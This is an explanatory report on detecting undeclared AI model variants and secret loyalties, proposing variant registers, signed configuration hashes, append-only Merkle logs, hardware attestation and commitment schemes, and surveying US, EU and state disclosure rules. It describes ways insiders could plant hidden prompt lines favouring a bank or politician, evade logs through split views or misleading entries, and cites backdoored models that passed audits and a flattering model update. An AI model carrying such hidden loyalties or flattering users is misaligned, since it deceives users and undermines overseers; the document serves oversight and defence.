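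Volkswagen's application for a certificate also had to describe and justify any device that changed how the emissions controls worked, so leaving one out was a false statement to the regulator, whatever the engineers' reasons for building it. AI developers rarely make such complete declarations about the versions they serve. The Future of Life Institute quotes a European code of practice whose signatories agree to report how a model should behave, which topics it should refuse and what its system prompt contains. If a system prompt included a line favouring a politician and the developer's report omitted it, an investigator could prove the omission without proving why anyone wrote the line.

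*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is more pessimistic about this kind of oversight. It argues that governance and public scrutiny may be able to deal with openly stated loyalties, but that secret ones are designed to escape them and therefore need technical solutions. The Volkswagen case partly supports this. The deception began in 2006 and lasted nine years, and regulators would have had no reason to ask about it without a technical measurement. Exposing the people who had approved the deception also required a threat to stop sales, an employee who disobeyed instructions, and prosecutors who could obtain the company's emails.

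A government that wanted the change would be harder to investigate. Its own regulators might not want to look into it, and secrecy laws could silence employees and auditors. The best remaining way to get evidence might be through a foreign court or regulator with authority over the developer, but only if users in that country had received the variant or the developer kept records there.

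## Keeping variants on record so that an undeclared one shows

In the invented bank case, the servers recorded that the prompt no longer matched the approved one, but they kept using it and nobody checked the records. A developer can set up its records so that a mismatch stops the altered version or alerts someone outside the team that made the change. The developer can still run experiments and regional versions as long as it lists them all, so that an unlisted one stands out.

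### What a variant register contains

A *variant register* is a dated record of every variant the developer serves, listing each one's content, audience, purpose, approver and end date. The fields below are one possible design, filled in for the experiment on shorter answers from the bank case, as reviewers approved it on 4 May.

| Field | Use | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Names one exact version; every edit gets a new identifier | FIN-SHORT, version 1 |
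| Type | Separates experiments, rollouts, legal versions, customer versions and safeguards | Experiment, treatment arm |
| Base | Names the ordinary version that the variant alters | Main consumer model, weights of 21 April |
| Exact change | Gives the full text of new instructions and the value of every altered setting or filter | Adds to the system prompt: "Answer questions about personal finance in at most 120 words." |
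| Hashes | Tie the entry to particular files | One each for weights, prompt, settings and filters |
| Audience | States the selection rule precisely enough to recalculate it | Half of consumer accounts in Portugal, by hash of the account identifier and this experiment's salt |
| Purpose | Records the reason before the results are in | Find out whether people abandon fewer conversations when answers are shorter |
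| Measures | Lists everything the team will compare | Length, follow-up questions, ratings |
| Expected effects | Gives testers a prediction to check | Shorter answers; no change in which companies they name |
| Author and approver | Names two people and the posts they held that day | An engineer on the consumer app; a reviewer from another department |
| Dates | Prevent a forgotten test from running for years | 5 May to 30 June |
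| Disclosure | States who may read the entry, and when | Outside auditor immediately; public on 14 July |

The register is useful only if servers answer requests using only the configurations listed in it. If a server finds no current entry for its configuration, it switches to the ordinary version and alerts someone outside the team. Under this rule, users in Portugal would never have received the line about the bank, because the prompt produced by the 12 May edit would have had no entry. To serve that line, somebody would have had to enter it in the register, where the auditor could read it.

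The developer can register each part of a product separately instead of registering every combination. The earlier example has 12,288 combinations but only 27 parts: 20 test arms, three regional configurations and four tiers. Parts can interact, as they may have in the flattering GPT-4o update, so the server should also log which combination it used for each answer.

Developers sometimes need to act before anyone can complete 12 fields. If users discover a way to get dangerous instructions out of a model, the safety team may want a new filter within minutes. The register could accept an emergency entry if two people on call approve it. The entry would expire after three days unless they completed it. An insider might misuse emergency entries, but an auditor could easily count how often each team uses them.

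### An identifier on each answer

OpenAI's "system_fingerprint" field lets developers notice that something behind the model has changed, but they can't check what the value stands for. A stronger identifier would come from the files themselves:

1. The server hashes the weights when it loads them. It also hashes the prompt, the settings and the filters, and repeats this whenever one of them changes. The settings should include the version of the software that runs the model.
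2. It joins the four hashes in a fixed order and hashes the result.
3. It checks that the register contains every part of the configuration, and falls back to the ordinary version if one is missing.
4. It attaches the identifier and the time to the answer, then signs all three with a secret key. The developer can't plausibly deny the record later, and a user can't forge one.

The calculation in the second step is

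$$I = H\big(H(w)\,\|\,H(p)\,\|\,H(s)\,\|\,H(f)\big)$$

where *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, the letters stand for weights, prompt, settings and filters, and ‖ means that one value follows another.

If the identifiers are accurate, two users can compare them instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. If the identifiers match, any difference in the answers is probably due to chance or personalisation. If they don't match, the register shows which part is different.

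A separate hash for the customer's own instructions would help with disputes about customer versions. Suppose a customer's assistant starts to favour one supplier. If the hash of the customer's instructions changed the same day and the developer's hashes did not, the investigator should start with the customer.

Identifiers would also help the developer find ordinary faults. With an identifier on each bad answer, Anthropic's engineers could have sorted the August 2025 complaints by configuration.

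A hash of a model's weights needs to be kept with a record of where the weights came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep cryptographically signed records of each checkpoint together with its data sources, training settings and test results. Comparing hashes works only on finished weights, because the weights, and therefore their hash, change constantly during training.

### What the second person approves

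A second signature adds little if the approver doesn't read the change, and the manager in the bank case said he hadn't. The approval screen should show the old and new text side by side, along with the model's answers to a fixed set of questions before and after the change.

The author and the approver then each sign the hash of the new configuration with their own key, and the servers accept the configuration only with both signatures. Any later edit invalidates the signatures. The approver should report to a different manager from the author, ideally one whose results don't depend on the experiment. Even an honest author and approver can miss a narrow change.

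### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

An employee who controls the register could add a false entry and backdate it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing important records on media that can be written once and read many times. This protects against someone who can edit files but can't replace the storage. Outsiders still have to trust the developer to show them the right copy.

A public *append-only log* lets outsiders check for themselves that nobody has removed or altered an old entry. The usual design is a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. For a log with four entries, the operator hashes each entry to get *h*₁ to *h*₄, then calculates

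$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

and signs the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. Anyone who has the entry can calculate *h*₃, combine it with those two values and check that the result is the signed root. A log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes for such a proof.

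A similar proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to the combined hash of entries five to eight. The operator supplies that combined hash, and anyone who kept the old root can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the new root. If somebody had altered the second entry in the meantime, the two would not match.

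These proofs do not prevent a *split view*, in which the operator keeps two logs and shows them to different people. A user in Portugal might see a log that contains the configuration with the line about the bank, so her app accepts the answer, while the auditor sees a log without that entry. Both logs only grow, and every proof is valid within its own log.

Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013, addresses this problem in web security. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has vouched for its identity. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar obtained a false certificate for Google, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, which return signed promises to include them. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued public certificates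 without such promises. Website owners can check the logs for certificates they never requested.

Certificate Transparency makes a split view risky. Chrome requires promises from more than one log, so an attacker would have to deceive or recruit several operators. Each operator also signs its roots. If two people obtain different roots from one log for the same number of entries, anyone can verify from the signatures that the operator cheated.

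The weakness is that somebody has to compare the roots. Engineers designed "gossip" protocols for browsers and websites to exchange roots, but browsers never widely adopted them. Chrome instead checks a sample of the promises its users receive against Google's own view of the logs. A newer approach uses *witnesses*, independent organisations that sign a root only if it extends the last one they signed. If an app requires signatures from three of five witnesses, two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If the app requires four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

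An AI developer could adopt the same design, with universities, regulators or rival companies as witnesses. Finding people to read the log would be harder. A website's owner knows which certificates she requested, but a bank's competitors couldn't recognise a harmful prompt from its hash, so someone would need permission to read the prompt itself.

### Checking that the recorded software ran

A log can prove that the developer recorded a configuration, but the server might run something else and attach the approved identifier to the answer. *Attestation*, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, addresses this.

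The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Before using the server, an app sends a random number, which the processor includes in its signed statement so that nobody can reuse an old one. The app checks the signature and looks for the hash in the public log. The software must also hash the weights, prompt, settings and filters it receives, because the processor's hash covers only the software itself.

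Cai and colleagues measured what this protection costs on one Nvidia H100 chip running a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

The busy server's output, which matters most to a company that charges by the token, fell by less than 3%. A large commercial model spread over many chips might lose more. Cai and colleagues also point out that users need published hashes for the weights and open-source components for the software that runs them. Without these, an app could verify that a server runs the software with a certain hash, but outsiders would not know what that software does. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer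 instead of the developer.

Apple has run a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. It handles requests from Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the servers' software images for researchers to inspect and records their hashes in an append-only log. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers that attest to running a logged image can read it. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address, and the design prevents the servers from identifying the user.

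If the design works as Apple describes, it provides good evidence that the server is running a published version of the software, and makes it difficult to send one person to a secretly altered server. It does not prove that researchers have found every flaw in that software or that the answers are balanced. The phone also assembles part of the request, so an instruction added there could slant the answer even if the server is running published software. Apple also designs the processors, so users have to trust one company for both hardware and software.

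Apple built the system mainly to protect private data. A chatbot developer that copied it would have to change how it runs experiments, because its servers could no longer identify accounts and assign them to arms. The app could instead assign the arm on the user's device and include it in the encrypted request.

### Publishing a test without spoiling it

A developer could reasonably object to an open register. Users could look up which arm of an experiment they are in, which would spoil the experiment. Competitors could read about products before release, and publishing the exact rules of a safeguard would help people evade it.

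A *commitment scheme* meets most of the first two objections. It lets the developer prove later that it wrote a description before the test began, without showing the description to anyone at the time. For the experiment on shorter answers, it would work like this:

1. On 4 May, the developer puts the complete register entry and configuration in a file *d*.
2. It draws a long random number *r*, which serves as a salt, and calculates the commitment

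$$c = H(r \,\|\, d)$$

3. It publishes *c* in the public log with a type and a deadline: "experiment, to be opened by 14 July". It keeps *r* and *d* secret.
4. The test runs from 5 May to 30 June.
5. On 14 July, the developer publishes *r* and *d*. Anyone can hash them and check that the result is *c*.

If the team had rewritten its stated purpose after the complaint of 2 June, the file would no longer produce the value published in May. No known method can find a different file and salt that give the same SHA-256 value.

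Without a salt, a competitor who knew the standard form could fill in the blanks and hash each guess to see if it matched. With 200 possible subjects and 5,000 plausible wordings for each, an ordinary computer could try all million guesses in about a second. A random 256-bit salt prevents this because each guess would have to be tested with up to 2²⁵⁶ possible salts.

The identifiers on answers need similar treatment, or users could compare them during the test. For each answer, the server can draw a random number *n* and give the user a sealed receipt instead:

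$$R = H(n \,\|\, I)$$

Two answers from the same arm then have unrelated receipts. When the test ends, the developer gives each user *n* and *I*, and the user can check them against the saved receipt. In July, the volunteers in Portugal could have sorted their 20 accounts into arms without access to the developer's logs.

A dishonest developer could publish several commitments with different descriptions and open only the one that suits it. The deadline for opening them prevents this, because everyone can see which ones are overdue. If a developer publishes 400 in a quarter and opens 397, it has to explain the other three. Extensions should be public and limited, since a test that never ends would otherwise stay secret.

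Safeguards need a different arrangement, because the developer may never be able to publish their details safely. It can publish the subject a safeguard covers and the approximate share of traffic affected, and record the exact rules in a sealed commitment that it opens only to an outside auditor. In the case of Claude Fable 5, the affected engineers could later have used sealed receipts to find out which answers Anthropic's limits had weakened.

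### When the entry is accurate but misleading

None of these methods can check whether a variant's stated purpose is true. A team can record a variant as a test of shorter answers, include an unrelated line about a bank in the file it commits, and have two people sign it, and every hash will still match.

Somebody therefore has to read the entries. A developer that ran 250 experiments at a time, as Bing did in 2013, would run about 6,500 a year if each lasted two weeks. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need 27 working weeks. Many of these tests concern layout, so one full-time auditor could read every change that affects the text of answers. Reading only a random 5% would take less time but would miss most isolated abuses. Even if someone planted 20 misleading entries, there would be a 36% chance that the auditor read none of them.

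An auditor can test an entry as well as read it. The prediction in the example is that answers will get shorter but name the same companies. She can run both configurations on questions about banks, insurers and politicians and check whether this is true. This is more useful than testing the model on general questions, because she knows from the entry what an honest change should and shouldn't do.

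A prompt is easier to review than weights because anyone can read it. A hash of the weights identifies a file of billions of numbers, and an auditor who has the file may still be unable to tell what the model will do in a rare situation. Lamerton and Roger's altered models passed for ordinary ones in most audits, and would also have passed a hash check if a developer had registered them.

The register also can't expose a loyalty in the main model. If someone trains the main model to favour a politician, every user gets the registered weights and no undeclared variant exists. In that case, training records and tests of the model itself matter more.

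### What current rules require

Governments already require some disclosure from AI developers, but none of the main rules requires a complete register of variants. The US government's purchasing rules come closest, but they cover only what the government buys.

| Rule | Does it reach individual variants? | Who sees the information | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-26-04 | Partly, if an agency asks for prompts, filters and other changes | The agency buying the model | In force since 11 December 2025, for two years unless extended |
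| US procurement clause GSAR 552.239-7001 | Partly, for material changes and changes made for foreign governments | The government's contracting officer | In force since 19 October 2026; formal rulemaking to follow |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | No, the documentation describes the model | The EU's AI Office on request; a separate set goes to companies that build on the model | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 |
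| EU code of practice | Partly, through the system prompt in a report on the most capable models | Mainly the AI Office | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Only new or substantially modified frontier models | The public, with incident reports going to the state | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No general duty to list them | The public and the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

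*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) implements President Trump's executive order on "woke AI". It repeats the order's rule that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. This comes close to banning covert political changes in models the government buys, though it might not cover a change that makes a model favor a particular bank.

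Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, help for users and a way to report bad answers. None of these would necessarily reveal a variant. An agency that wants more may ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency may also ask what the vendor added, such as its own prompt, filters or further training.

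These additional requests are optional, and Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as weights, where practicable. Agencies should also consider asking for updates when a vendor adds new features, but they do not have to get an entry for each experiment. National security systems are exempt. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, and before extending them at the latest.

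The procurement clause comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. GSA narrowed its drafts of the clause during 2026. According to Jenner & Block, a law firm, the March draft would have made contractors disclose all AI systems they used on a contract, and whether anyone had modified or configured those systems to comply with other governments' rules or commercial frameworks. The draft that GSA (2026) published for comment on 17 June expressly banned contractors from introducing partisan or ideological bias through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other configuration. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* reports that GSA dropped the ban from the final text, which calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity.

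The final clause still requires contractors to disclose whether a covered model "has been modified or configured at the request of a foreign government" or to meet that government's requirements, as MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains. The duty applies to the model that the US government is buying, so it would not make OpenAI describe a separate version for officials in the United Arab Emirates, for example. A change made to comply with California's law also appears to fall outside the wording, although an agency could ask about it under M-26-04.

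The clause requires 30 days' written notice before a material change such as adding or replacing a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes a separate duty to report, within seven days, a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse. A line favouring a company might meet that description, while an ordinary test of shorter answers probably would not. Someone who added the line secretly is unlikely to report it, but failing to report it would itself breach the clause.

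The contractor may not know about the change either. Legal 500 notes that a company reselling another developer's model depends on that developer for the information. The government can run its own automated tests for bias and suspend a model at any time, which gives it more power than most customers have. When a system uses reasoning, retrieval or actions, contractors must also provide an audit trail with a summary of the recorded steps, but MeriTalk notes that this doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning. The summary also might not identify the prompt or weights.

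*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. Some descriptions still call the clause a proposal. It covers systems that receive or produce government data and have a language model as a material feature. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI, and it gives ordinary ChatGPT or Claude users no right to see anything.

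In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date. The documentation must cover the model's design, training and testing, but it need not list experiments or regional prompts. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the code of practice, which developers can sign to help show compliance, reports on models that pose systemic risks cover system prompts. Signatories update a report when a change materially undermines their reasons for accepting the model's risks, which a system prompt line favouring a bank in one country would seldom do.

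California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines by deaths, serious injuries or damage above high thresholds. New York's law is similar. Neither law requires developers to list their A/B tests or customer versions, and a covert political slant would usually fall below the thresholds for harm.

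Customers can therefore get more from a contract than from these laws. A hospital could require the developer to register every variant its staff receive, label each answer with the variant's identifier and let an auditor read the register. The contract could also exclude the hospital from experiments on medical advice, and an experimental variant's identifier on such an answer would then be a breach.
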